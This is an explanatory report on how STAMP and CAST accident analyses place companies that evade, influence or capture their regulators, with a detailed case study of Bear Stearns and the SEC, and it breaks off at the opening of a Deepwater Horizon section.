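# How STAMP accident analyses represent companies that evade or influence their regulators

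## What STAMP and CAST are, and where a regulated company sits in them

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published it in 2004. She and her colleagues have applied it to a failed satellite launch, a contaminated town water supply and a friendly-fire shootdown. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control over a system's behaviour. The controls range from a plant's valves and software, through its managers, to the regulators and legislators above them. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the method for analysing a past accident with the model. A companion method described in *STPA Handbook*, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), is for finding hazards before an accident, and analysts have recently applied it to AI developers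 and AI systems.

In STAMP, a regulated company is part of the control system. Unlike a valve, a company can work out what its regulator will check, choose what to report and press for different rules.

### Safety as a control problem

Investigators have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the 2004 paper that introduced STAMP, Leveson objected that the links in such a chain depend heavily on who draws it. In 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into mountains near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed R instead of ROZO into the flight computer and so selected the wrong radio beacon. Leveson lists seven explanations for the keystroke that all fit the same events, including a hurried crew, a chart that did not match the computer's database, poor training and the lack of an international standard.

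Chain-of-events models also explain accidents poorly when no component failed. At a chemical reactor in England, the programmers were told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It therefore held the flow at that level, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although every component had worked as specified.

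The reactor lacked an enforced rule that water must flow whenever catalyst does. In STAMP, such a rule is called a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold if the hazard is to be avoided. Safety in this view belongs to the whole system, so whether a valve is safe depends on what it is connected to. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) counts financial losses as accidents alongside deaths and injuries, so the method can also be applied to a bank failure.

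Leveson's list of things that can enforce a constraint includes the physical design of a machine, maintenance procedures, managers, regulations, culture and self-interest. To illustrate self-interest, she gives one explanation for the financial crisis of the late 2000s, in which investment banks lost this restraint on risk-taking when they sold shares to the public, because losses would then fall on shareholders who had little control over the people taking the risks. Self-interest is a safeguard in this example, but it can also be a reason to defeat other safeguards, and most of the difficulty with regulated companies comes from that second role.

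The basic unit of the model is a loop. A controller takes control actions that affect a controlled process, and feedback about the process returns to the controller. Leveson takes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby four conditions for the loop to work:

- The controller has a goal, which in STAMP is the safety constraint it must enforce.
- It can affect the state of the process.
- It can find out what that state is.
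- It has a model of the process.

The process model consists of the controller's beliefs about how the process works, what state it is in and how that state can change. A thermostat's process model contains only the current temperature, the target, and perhaps a rule or two about how the temperature changes. A refinery manager needs a larger one that covers the condition of the safety equipment, the training of the workforce and how far people follow the safety rules. A regulator needs the same kind of beliefs about every company it oversees.

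Accidents often begin when a controller's process model stops matching the process. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control room indicator seemed to show a valve's position but showed only that power had reached the valve, so the operators' picture of the plant was wrong. Leveson repeats the systems theory principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Her 2004 classification of control flaws lists four ways feedback can go wrong: the designers never provided it, the communication channel has a flaw, the information comes late, or the sensor gives incorrect information or none. A company's false report to its regulator would fit in the last category, along with a faulty altimeter. That category describes what the controller received, but not why the information was wrong or missing.

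### From the legislature to the operating process

Control loops form a hierarchy. Leveson's general diagram of the safety control structure for a regulated industry in the United States has one column for developing a system and another for operating it, with links between them. For example, an aircraft maker controls the design directly but depends on airlines to report how the aircraft behaves in service. The operating column runs as follows.

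| Level | Control passed down | Feedback returned from below |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and state legislatures | Legislation | Government reports, lobbying, hearings and open meetings, accidents |
| Regulatory agencies, industry and user associations, unions, insurers, courts | Regulations, standards, certification, legal penalties, case law | Accident and incident reports, operations and maintenance reports, change reports, whistleblowers |
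| Company management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Operations reports |
| Operations management | Work instructions | Problem reports, audit reports, change requests |
| Operating process (human and automated controllers) | Commands to the physical equipment | Sensor readings |

The structure varies by country and industry, and Leveson does not think every industry needs a government regulator. She prefers that company management take responsibility, because it directly controls design and operations, and that government step in where companies are unwilling or unable to protect the public.

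The diagram has included lobbying from the start, as an upward arrow to the legislature. The 2004 paper describes it as one of the ways Congress learns whether its controls work or whether it needs more of them. Some lobbying does provide that information, since a trade association may know better than any legislator that a rule is unworkable. But a lobbyist is usually also trying to change what the legislature does. In control-loop terms, the lobbyist is part of the controlled process and is trying to alter the controller's goal or powers. The diagram uses the same "feedback" label for this influence as for the information.

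The company itself writes most of what a regulator receives from below. The exceptions are whistleblowers' reports and accidents that nobody can hide. Regulators also depend on companies because standards can take years to write, so in a fast-moving industry the higher levels tend to set general objectives and leave the details to people closer to the work. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher whose layered model of society's risk controls Leveson built on, describes this shift in American regulation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He reports public concern that general rules leave too much to companies, and that governments responded by requiring companies to document how they comply. This documentation gives the regulator more feedback, but the company still writes it.

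### How a CAST analysis proceeds

CAST has nine steps. Analysts need not finish one before starting the next.

1. Identify the system and the hazard involved in the loss.
2. Identify the safety constraints that go with that hazard.
3. Document the safety control structure: who was responsible for what, with which controls and which feedback.
4. Establish the events that led directly to the loss.
5. Analyse the physical process and find out why the physical controls did not prevent the hazard.
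6. Move up the structure, asking at each level how and why it allowed or contributed to the inadequate control below.
7. Examine coordination and communication among the controllers.
8. Determine how the system and its controls changed, and perhaps weakened, over time.
9. Generate recommendations.

The sixth step brings regulators and legislators into the analysis. There is some evidence that a STAMP analysis finds things other methods miss. Margaret Stringfellow, one of Leveson's students, compared a STAMP-based analysis of a drone crash in Arizona with a published one that used a standard checklist of human errors. Leveson reports that the STAMP analysis found everything in the published one and added factors higher up, including problems in the aviation regulator's approval process. The comparison covered only one accident and came from the group that developed the method.

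For each controller the analyst fills in four headings: its safety-related responsibilities, the context in which it decided, its unsafe decisions and control actions, and the flaws in its process model. Leveson teaches the procedure on an invented accident at a chemical company called Citichem. Rainwater gets into a tank of a chemical that reacts violently with water, and a toxic cloud kills more than four hundred people in the neighbouring city of Oakbridge. The entry for the city government shows how the headings divide the material:

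- **Responsibilities.** The city had to protect the public, approve only development that kept risk acceptable, and maintain its emergency plans.
- **Context.** Developers and local businesses were pressing for growth, which would bring jobs and tax revenue. The plant passed several federal workplace safety inspections every year.
- **Unsafe decisions and control actions.** The city approved a children's park near the plant fence, refused money to update the evacuation plan, and took the plant manager's word that the risks were acceptable.
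- **Process model flaws.** Officials thought the plant less dangerous than it was and assumed that a safe past meant a safe future.

An analyst using CAST asks why an action made sense to the person who took it. Much of the answer appears under the context heading. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, lists habits that CAST is meant to break, including hindsight bias and a focus on blame. Leveson tells analysts to start by assuming that most people have good intentions, a premise that has both critics and defenders.

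Context is also the most loosely defined of the four headings. In her 2011 book, Leveson rejects treating value systems and other influences on a decision as ordinary inputs to the controller, because this would oversimplify their role and origin. She calls a full classification of contextual factors premature and instead offers Stringfellow's list of nine things to look for. One of the nine is pressure, which may involve time, production, incentives or politics.

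In the Citichem example, a property developer tries to influence a public authority. The developer sells homes before the city has approved them, to put pressure on the council, and campaigns against a leaflet on emergency response for fear that it will hurt sales. The city's table includes this only as a line about pressure from developers, which is treated as part of the context in which the city worked, much like the narrow road to the plant. Leveson draws up no table for the developer, so the analysis doesn't list the developer's responsibilities, unsafe decisions or beliefs about the risk. She says that she is not attempting a complete analysis, and her recommendations suggest that the city might make developers assess how new building affects safety.

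Citichem refuses, for competitive reasons, to disclose which chemicals it uses, so the hospital cannot prepare. The analysis lists this policy as an unsafe decision in the table for corporate management and as context in the table for the emergency services. Neither entry is wrong, but a reader who had only the second table would learn that the information was missing without learning much about who withheld it or why.

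### The company's two positions

A company appears twice because of its place in the hierarchy. It is a controlled process under its regulator, from which it receives rules and penalties and to which it sends reports. It is also the controller of its plant, because it sets policy, provides money and staff, and receives the plant's reports. Leveson notes that a controlled process may itself control something lower down, and that its flaws are then of the same kinds as any other controller's.

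An analyst who finds that a company disregarded a regulation can record this in the regulator's loop, as a control action that the regulator provided and the company did not follow, or in the company's loop, as an unsafe decision by management with its own context and process model. Recording it in the company's loop explains more of the company's reasons, but it tends to leave out how those reasons relate to the regulator, because the analyst is now studying the loop between management and plant.

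When a room cools, the thermostat's sensor registers the drop in temperature and the heater comes on. The room's temperature does not depend on when the sensor will next take a reading.

Suppose an inspector visits a chemical plant every March, on a date the company knows. The company overhauls its relief valves in February and neglects them for the rest of the year. Each March the inspector tests the valves, finds them in order and writes an accurate report. The regulator's process model is still wrong for most of the year, even though no instrument was faulty and nobody lied. An extra visit on another fixed date would add another few weeks of good maintenance. Unannounced visits would do more, because the company could no longer time the work to the inspection.

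In STAMP's terms, the regulator's feedback was inadequate and its process model did not match the process. Why the mismatch arose is harder to explain in those terms, because the state of the valves depended on how the company expected the inspector to behave. To anticipate this, the regulator's model of the company would have to include the company's model of the regulator. The four conditions for control allow this, but a thermostat never needs such a model, and neither version of Leveson's classification of control flaws has a separate entry for it.

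The company can also influence how it is controlled, whereas a room cannot change its thermostat's target temperature. The company can ask the legislature for a laxer standard or a smaller inspectorate, and sometimes gets it.

### Strategic companies, evasion and capture

A strategic company is one whose actions and reports depend on what it expects its regulator to do, like the plant with the February overhaul. An honest company can be strategic too, for example by keeping its valves in order all year because it expects surprise visits. Deterrence works only on companies that look ahead in this way.

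Evasion is narrower and means conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, by covertly breaking the rule, using a loophole or misreporting. Kwon and Leveson (2017) describe a clear case in *System Theoretic Safety Analysis of the Sewol-Ho Ferry Accident in South Korea*. About half an hour after the Sewol left port in April 2014, the shipping association's officer received fictitious figures from the ferry for its passengers, vehicles and cargo.

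Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. It differs from evasion, in which a company gets around a rule without changing it, because under capture the rule or its enforcement comes to favour the industry. Rasmussen describes something close to capture in a map of conflicts in shipping, based on accidents to tankers and car ferries. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition neutralised the insurers and national administrations that should have acted as checks. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which certify ships as sound, and together they failed to keep legislators properly informed. Rasmussen does not use the word capture, and establishing it would also require evidence that the societies' decisions came to favour the owners at the expense of safety.

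### Migration towards the boundary

Companies also become dangerous without trying to evade or influence their regulators. Migration is a system's drift towards higher risk under cost and competitive pressure. Rasmussen gave the standard account of it.

Rasmussen pictures all the ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. The company fails economically beyond the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable to the staff beyond the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it can lead to an accident. Managers push work away from the economic edge by asking for efficiency, and workers move away from the workload edge by finding easier methods. Both movements lead towards the third edge. People vary their methods from day to day, which he compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and so they keep discovering cheaper and easier ones. Safety campaigns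 counter this drift only as long as somebody keeps them up.

Backup protections can make the drift harder to see. Where a plant has several independent defences, violating one has no visible effect, so people come to see the violation as harmless. How close one department is to causing an accident then depends on what other departments have done to the remaining defences. Rasmussen's example is the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, an unsuitable berth and pressure to keep to time had come from different people in different organisations, who were each trying to run part of the business cheaply and were not well placed to see the combination.

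Leveson builds this account into STAMP, and the eighth step of CAST is partly meant to trace the drift. She adds, following Rasmussen, that the drift is predictable and perhaps controllable because it is a search for cheaper ways of working. Migration is therefore a systematic response to incentives, as evasion is. But a migrating company is responding to costs and competitors, and may not know how close it is to the limit of safe operation, while an evading company is responding to the rule and the people who enforce it.

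Drift and deliberate evasion can look identical from outside. A run of skipped inspections may come from a maintenance department that slowly lost staff, or from a manager who judged that nobody would check. The distinction matters for the remedy. Rasmussen thinks the most promising approach is to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to those who work near them. This should help people who have drifted, but it does little about a company that knows where the boundary is and conceals its own position. Rasmussen recognizes that information may not be enough. After asking whether decision makers have the knowledge and competence to control a hazard, he asks separately whether they will act properly, and whether regulation does anything to correct their priorities. He leaves those questions to the analyst.

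An analyst with evidence of evasion or capture can therefore record it as bad feedback, a rule that the company did not follow, an unsafe decision by company management, a flaw in the regulator's process model, part of the regulator's context, or one more pressure behind a long drift. Analysts have used STAMP and CAST on cases of this kind in finance, offshore drilling, shipping, nuclear power and aviation. This report examines where in the model they put the company's conduct.

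## Bear Stearns and the 2008 financial crisis

On Thursday 13 March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, that it would be unable to operate normally the next day. An emergency loan from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept it open until the weekend, when JP Morgan, a larger bank, agreed to buy it. In *Engineering Financial Safety*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by Leveson, Spencer (2012) treated the event as an engineering accident and analysed it with CAST. Finance has no machinery, unlike the aircraft, refineries and railways that analysts had already studied with the method.

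Melissa Spencer, who had worked in finance as a technology consultant during the crisis, chose Bear Stearns after reading its executives' testimony. They had all likened the collapse to an act of God, which she thought a dangerous excuse for the failure of a system that people built and ran. She said her account would contain no good or bad characters, only incomplete designs and mistaken mental models. This follows CAST's premise of good intentions and affects how the analysis presents the bank's dealings with its regulators.

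### A balance sheet in place of a reactor

In CAST, the bottom of the control structure is meant to be a physical process. Spencer instead uses the bank's balance sheet, on which assets equal liabilities plus equity (the owners' stake). This equation always holds, even when a bank's equity is below zero, so the four hazards define what went wrong.

| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| The bank cannot pay its debts. | The bank must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. |
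| The bank owes more than it owns. | The bank must always have a solvent balance sheet. |
| The market cannot determine what a financial instrument is worth. | Market participants must be able to determine its value. |
| The market cannot determine whether the bank is creditworthy. | Market participants must be able to determine its creditworthiness. |

A borrower is insolvent when its debts exceed the value of its assets, even if it has made every payment on time. A homeowner who misses a mortgage payment on a house that has risen in value is short of cash but still solvent. A bank that is short of cash can quickly become insolvent. When it sells assets to raise cash, the sales push down their price, the lower price makes the bank look insolvent, and wary lenders then force it to sell more.

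The constraints were harder to write than those for a machine, such as a rule that aircraft must keep apart, because a bank that could repay every debt at any moment would make no profit. Spencer therefore accepts risk and even greed as permanent features of finance. In her analysis, everyone may maximise profit as long as the four constraints hold, and the market can regulate itself unless something such as unequal information interferes.

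### The market as actuator and sensor

In a control loop, an actuator carries out the controller's commands and a sensor measures the result. Bear's traders could not change the balance sheet alone, because someone outside the bank had to agree to every purchase, sale or loan. The market was therefore the bank's actuator. It was also the sensor, since the bank and everyone else learned from market prices what the bank's assets were worth.

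Once the market showed that Bear Stearns might be in trouble, lenders stopped dealing with the bank, and it lost its means of correcting the trouble. A thermometer in a reactor, by contrast, does not jam the cooling valve when it registers overheating. Enough rumours can ruin a sound bank. Spencer contrasts this with a dam, which stays intact however many people believe it has a crack. She ends by treating the market as a controller too, although she calls this a major simplification because no single participant sets its prices.

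Bear had invested heavily in mortgages and in securities backed by them. It paid for much of this with repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a bank sells securities and promises to buy them back soon afterwards, often the next day, for slightly more. The main events in her account are these:

- **July and August 2007.** Two hedge funds that Bear managed went bankrupt, and the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave the bank a negative outlook.
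- **30 January 2008.** Bear's treasurer reported an accounting error that had overstated its available cash and liquid assets by $5 billion. The SEC demanded daily reports.
- **3 March.** The SEC inspected these liquid reserves and found no significant issues.
- **10 March.** The rating agency Moody's downgraded 15 of Bear's mortgage securities, and investors began to panic. The reserves stood at $18 billion.
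- **11 and 12 March.** Goldman Sachs refused a routine $5 million transaction with Bear, then accepted it a day later for a higher fee. The media reported the refusal, and Bear paid out $1.1 billion to trading partners who wanted more collateral.
- **13 March.** Bear told the SEC that it could not operate normally the next day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $12.9 billion.
- **16 March.** JP Morgan agreed to buy Bear for $2 a share, a price that the two banks later raised to $10.

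The bank's own account is similar. At the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Hearing on "The Shadow Banking System"* (2010), Bear's former chief financial officer, Samuel Molinaro, blamed inaccurate rumours that grew into a panic. The bank had expected to report a profit for the quarter. Paul Friedman, who had overseen its repo desk, said that from 2006 the bank had replaced unsecured short-term loans with repos because it thought lenders who held good collateral would be less likely to leave.

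Regulators had believed much the same. ThinkAdvisor (2009) quotes testimony by Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division in charge, that supervisors did not anticipate a run on a well-capitalised securities firm. This suggests that the bank and its regulator had the same flaw in their process models, and that neither had misled the other.

Bear Stearns's own planning, however, seems to have reflected its exposure to a loss of funding better than the SEC's test did, though not well enough to save the bank. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General that a senator had requested after the collapse, describes both tests. The SEC tested whether Bear could survive a year without unsecured loans, assuming that secured loans would continue. Bear's test covered 60 days and did not assume that secured funding would always be available.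 From November 2006, the bank also worked to arrange committed loans in advance. The auditors concluded that Bear had not been wholly surprised.

### Where self-interest appears in the tables

Spencer does not leave self-interest out. She enters it in several places, under headings that have different consequences for the rest of the analysis.

| What the entry records | Controller | Heading |
|---|---|---|
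| Banks constantly look for loopholes and find them. | Regulators | Context |
| Banks have growing political and social power and generally favour looser regulation. | Regulators | Context |
| Bank staff earn vastly more than regulators. | Regulators | Context |
| Regulators believed that financial institutions would regulate themselves to stay competitive. | Regulators | Process model flaw |
| Regulators did not ensure that credit ratings came from agencies the banks did not pay. | Regulators | Unsafe decision |
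| The pay structure gave employees conflicting incentives. | Bear Stearns | Flaw in the control algorithm |
| Bear believed that its pay scheme would make employees act in the firm's interest. | Bear Stearns | Process model flaw |

A control algorithm is the procedure by which a controller turns its beliefs into actions. Spencer treats pay as part of that procedure, so she can trace its effects through the control structure. A trader who made money for the bank could point to the gain and claim a bonus, but the correction for a loss had to pass from the shareholders through the executive committee, the chief executive and the business unit to reach the trader. Spencer concludes that employees received credit for gains but did not have to answer for losses, and recommends that regulators make pay reflect both or limit it across the industry.

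Spencer records loophole-seeking as context and draws much less from it. In her discussion, she attributes loopholes to the number of agencies with overlapping jurisdictions and proposes a single regulator. That would close gaps between agencies, but a bank can also find gaps within one agency's rules. None of her recommendations address the banks' political power or the difference in pay between regulators and the people they oversee.

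Her history of banking contains far more about this conduct than the CAST tables do. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated banks that take deposits from those that underwrite securities. From the 1960s investment banks sold funds that worked like deposit accounts, with cheques and debit cards. Commercial banks pressed to enter the securities business, and the Federal Reserve let them earn first 5% and then 25% of their revenue from it. In 1998 the merger that created Citigroup broke the law outright. The Federal Reserve approved it temporarily on condition that the company comply within two years, and lobbyists pushed more urgently for repeal. Congress repealed the separation in 1999, before the deadline.

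These episodes include the use of a loophole, pressure on a regulator and a successful campaign to change the law. The regulators' table lists the corresponding unsafe decision as allowing the distinction between the two kinds of bank to erode. This is fair to the regulators, who did allow it, but the entry omits the companies that worked for the change. The two lines of context about loopholes and political power do not connect those companies to the erosion.

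Bear's table has a related gap, because none of its safety responsibilities concerns what the bank owed its regulators. They include staying solvent, informing the market accurately, protecting shareholders and keeping employees in line with the firm's interests. If Bear had misled the SEC, the analysis would have had no stated duty against which to judge that conduct.

The bank also tried to influence how outsiders measured it. Its treasurer, Robert Upton, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he asked Standard & Poor's for "some forbearance" in August 2007. The agency placed Bear on a negative outlook anyway. The request was not dishonest, but in STAMP terms a controller was asking its sensor to change a reading. The CAST analysis includes the downgrade in its list of events but not the request.

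### The no-fraud assumption and the loop left undrawn

Before beginning the causal analysis, Spencer assumes that nobody in the market committed outright fraud and that "no information was purposely misrepresented". The assumption comes directly after a table in which the regulators' first responsibility is to ensure that there is no fraud or misleading conduct. Two of the four hazards concern whether the market can learn what an instrument is worth and whether a bank is sound. The assumption excludes deliberate misreporting, which is an obvious way for either hazard to arise.

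There were practical reasons for this assumption. She worked from public accounts and warns that her analysis may lack detail on how control and feedback worked inside the bank. Accusing a firm of fraud on that basis would have been rash, and the Inquiry Commission's published conclusion on Bear does not accuse it of fraud either. But the thesis does not support the view that honest error is enough to explain the reporting, because it assumed honest error and never tested the alternative.

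Spencer also chose to make Bear's management the controller in the main loop and the balance sheet the controlled process. Regulators appear outside the loop, chiefly as a source of missing instructions, such as a clear limit on borrowing. She notes in passing that the same diagram could show federal regulators controlling the bank and its balance sheet, but she does not draw that version. She also says early on that she is mainly interested in the rules regulators write rather than in their day-to-day supervision of firms. A bank's handling of its regulator would be easiest to see in that supervision.

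She simplifies further by combining the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury into one group of federal regulators. This is reasonable when an analyst knows little about how the agencies worked together, but the analysis then cannot show a bank preferring one agency to another.

### How the banks came under the SEC

The investment banks had such a preference. The SEC had long regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities for customers, but no American agency supervised the parent companies as a whole. A 2002 European Union directive required American firms to show that they had such a supervisor at home or face significant restrictions on their European business. In 2004 the SEC created the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. If a parent company accepted supervision of the whole group, its broker-dealer could calculate its required capital by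 a new method based on mathematical models.

The SEC Office of Inspector General says firms joined because of the European requirement and the more favourable treatment of their capital. Michael Halloran, who served at the SEC under its chairman Christopher Cox, gives a third reason in *Systemic Risks and the Bear Stearns Crisis* (2009). He writes that the banks asked the SEC to take the role and were adamant that they did not want a banking regulator, because they feared it would make them reduce their leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its equity. At 33 to 1, roughly Bear's ratio before the collapse, a fall of about 3% in the value of the assets wipes out the owners' stake. Bank of America, which had a banking regulator, stood at 11.6 to 1 at the end of 2007.

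Spencer's history chapter calls the programme voluntary and explains the European motive, but her CAST table for the regulators includes neither fact. The table's context entries mention a complicated set of agencies but not that a bank had a say in which of them would supervise it. Leveson's general diagram has no obvious place for the bank's influence either, because it assumes that the regulator is above the company.

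In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox blamed the programme's failure on this voluntary basis, saying that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme and diminished its perceived mandate. The programme was already ending. Of the five banks that the SEC supervised directly, two had been sold or had agreed to a sale, one had failed, and two were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

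Halloran disagrees with Cox about the banks' power to withdraw, arguing that the SEC could have changed its rules to prevent a bank from leaving, or delayed a departure for as long as the public interest required, and that it also had considerable persuasive power. The staff of the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the programme, said in their reply to the audit that they had always had broad authority to make a firm raise capital or shrink, which is hard to reconcile with Cox's explanation. The auditors, however, found that the staff had acted as though they had no mandate to demand more capital while Bear's ratio stayed above the threshold. The evidence that banks chose the SEC to avoid a stricter regulator is therefore stronger than the evidence that a threat to leave held the SEC back.

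### The SEC as controller

The audit and the staff's reply contain enough information to fill in the control loop that Spencer mentioned, with the SEC as the controller and Bear Stearns as the controlled process.

| Part of the loop | What the SEC had | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The programme was to catch weaknesses that might endanger regulated firms or the wider financial system. | Staff thought it was not their job to dictate Bear's business strategy. |
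| Control actions | Capital and liquidity standards, and authority to impose conditions | Bear met the standards and still collapsed. Staff did not press it to cut its mortgage holdings or leverage. |
| Process model | A bank might lose its unsecured loans for a year but keep its secured ones. | Lenders refused even good collateral. |
| Feedback | Company filings, regular meetings and inspections | Several reports and checks were less informative than they appeared. |

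Bear Stearns comfortably passed the SEC's capital and liquidity tests. By its own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate, its ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets stayed above the 10% threshold throughout. The SEC required it to hold $5 billion in liquid reserves, and in early March 2008 it had as much as $21 billion. SEC staff knew that its mortgage holdings were growing and sometimes exceeded the bank's internal limits.

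The feedback is where a company's own interests matter most. The SEC Office of Inspector General describes four weaknesses in it:

- **Risk figures.** Bear reported its value at risk, an estimate of the largest loss it should expect over a given period at a given level of confidence. It used these numbers more for regulatory reporting than for managing risk. Traders relied on different models, so the reported risk was not the risk that they thought they were taking.
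- **Quarter-end balance sheets.** In early 2006 SEC staff believed that Bear was still managing its balance sheet at the end of each quarter. The auditors inferred that the bank knew its leverage affected how the market saw it.
- **Auditors.** The programme's rules called for external auditors to report on each firm's risk controls. SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do this work, without explicit authority to make the change.
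- **Inspections.** The SEC admitted four of the five banks, Bear among them, before it had finished inspecting them.

The quarter-end practice resembles the chemical plant that overhauls its valves before each March inspection. A balance sheet can be accurate for its date but a poor guide to the firm's finances in the weeks between reports. The SEC's staff knew of the practice, so it did not deceive them, and its intended audience was probably investors. The practice is also consistent with an assumption that nobody misrepresented information, if that means only that nobody printed a false number. The inadequate auditing and early approvals were the SEC's own decisions. They gave firms more room to shape what the agency learned, but they are not evidence that Bear Stearns did so.

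One transaction shows how a capital rule can affect what a company reports. In June 2007 Bear lent money to one of its failing hedge funds and took mortgage securities as collateral. According to Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the auditors, Bear carried all the risk of further losses on those securities, much as if it owned them. Yet it may have set aside less capital than ownership would have required, and the loan appeared to postpone a large loss of capital. Kyle also said that banks under stress generally have an incentive to delay writing down assets, because each write-down reduces the capital that the regulator counts. Such delays make a bank's reports less accurate when the regulator most needs them.

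The staff of the Division of Trading and Markets called the audit fundamentally flawed. They complained that the auditors had not interviewed the division's senior managers, that Kyle had spent only three hours with staff, and that the findings relied on informal notes. They compared their standards to a ten-foot levee, two feet higher than international rules required, facing a fifteen-foot storm surge. The auditors did not claim to have found the cause of the collapse, and had no specific evidence that any of the weaknesses they identified contributed to it. The audit is good evidence about the quality of the SEC's feedback, but much weaker evidence about whether better feedback would have saved Bear.

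### The dispute over the 2004 rule and leverage

Many critics have said that the programme removed a limit on leverage. One was Lee Pickard, a former director of the same SEC division, who argued in August 2008 that the losses came from too little capital and a lack of constraints on debt. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the earlier rules required broker-dealers either to keep debt below 15 times their net capital or to hold net capital of at least 2% of certain customer balances. The new programme set no leverage limit.

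The division's staff replied that the large firms were already using the second option, which had existed since 1975. That option restrained borrowing indirectly, by requiring a firm to discount the value of its securities when it calculated its capital. The 12-to-1 cap that Pickard described had therefore not applied to these firms, so the SEC could not have lifted it in 2004. The old rules covered the broker-dealers but not their parent companies.

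In testimony to the Senate, the law professor John Coffee (2009) made a different complaint, which this reply does not answer. He argued that the programme let the major banks determine their own capital adequacy and permissible leverage by designing their own credit risk models. He also thought that their ability to "race over the cliff" depended on exemptions they had obtained from the SEC. On his account, the banks gained influence over how the SEC measured them, regardless of what had happened to the old limit.

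Halloran agrees in part with both sides. The SEC did not create the banks' high leverage, which was already above 30 to 1 in some cases. But the agency accepted more leverage in the parent companies than it had previously allowed in their broker-dealers, and let it rise somewhat afterwards. At the end of January 2008, Bear had $476 billion in assets and $12 billion in equity, a ratio of almost 40 to 1. The capital rules weighted assets by their supposed risk, which reduced the $476 billion to $120 billion and produced the reassuring capital ratio of 10%.

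Halloran also describes how the banks told the SEC that much of their repo borrowing should not count toward leverage, because they had lent similar sums to others and the two sides matched. The SEC accepted this "matched book" argument, which greatly reduced the reported leverage. However, much of the funding was due within days, and Bear Stearns had to renew it or find the cash. Halloran adds that any call for less leverage would have met protests that American banks could no longer compete abroad, an argument that business groups were already making.

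The claim that the SEC abolished a fixed leverage cap for these banks appears to be wrong, but there is good evidence that they won a more favourable way of measuring their capital, which the SEC's own inspector general lists among their reasons for joining. Spencer's entry, that there was no clear requirement on acceptable leverage, is correct either way. It records the missing limit as a fault in the instructions Bear received and does not mention that the banks had sought out the regulator least likely to set one.

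### Causes and recommendations

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel of ten private citizens, to investigate the crisis as a whole. The commission attributed Bear's failure to risky mortgage assets, reliance on short-term funding and high leverage, and traced these problems to weak governance and risk management. It thought pay linked to return on equity had encouraged borrowing and a focus on short-term gains. It also blamed the SEC for inadequate supervision that allowed too much leverage and too little liquidity.

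Spencer lists seven causes. Three concern the bank:

- Its managers trusted the market not to change its behaviour.
- They diversified within the mortgage market when they should have diversified across markets.
- Employees gained from successes without paying for losses.

The other four concern regulation:

- The system of agencies was too complicated.
- Regulators paid too much attention to nominally healthy balance sheets and too little to the safety of the market.
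- They did not secure an unbiased source of credit ratings.
- They confused the health of individual banks with that of the economy.

The two lists overlap considerably, and she says that her contribution is the method rather than the conclusions, which are not especially new. She criticises the Commission for hindsight and for looking for villains. It reported, for example, that Bear paid out 58% of its 2007 revenue in compensation and never asked the executive responsible for the failed hedge funds to return any money, but it did not explain how such pay had become normal or what the law allowed. Her explanation of pay goes further because it identifies the unequal routes by which gains and losses reached traders, which a regulator could change.

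The Commission names the SEC and what the agency failed to restrict, whereas the CAST analysis spreads responsibility for supervision across a group of regulators. The Commission could also question executives and officials under oath. Spencer acknowledges that an analyst with such access would improve on her work. That analyst could also have tested the assumption that there was no fraud.

Her first recommendation is a single regulator for the financial sector. She proposes it for simplicity and coordination, but it would also largely have ended the banks' ability to choose among American agencies. She also wants regulators to study the complexity of the whole system, oversee pay, and check that banks can survive the loss of any one type of funding. Another recommendation would require banks to periodically assess the safety of their own control structures. This relies on banks to report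 their own weaknesses to the regulator, and she does not say how the regulator would check for deliberate omissions.

It is uncertain whether a stricter regulator would have saved Bear. Three members of the Inquiry Commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dissented from its report and pointed out that financial firms had also failed in European countries with stricter regulation than the United States. Their comparison is broad and does not isolate the effect of leverage limits on an investment bank. The banks' choice of the SEC is well documented, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about treating that choice as the cause of the collapse.

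## Deepwater Horizon and the Minerals Management Service

Unlike the investment banks, which had some choice of regulator in 2004, an oil company that wanted to drill in the federal waters of the Gulf of Mexico had to deal with the Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the US Department of the Interior. MMS leased out the seabed, collected the government's revenue from it and enforced the safety rules. In March 2008 BP paid MMS a little over $34 million for a lease on nine square miles of the Gulf, according to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP's first well on the lease was Macondo.

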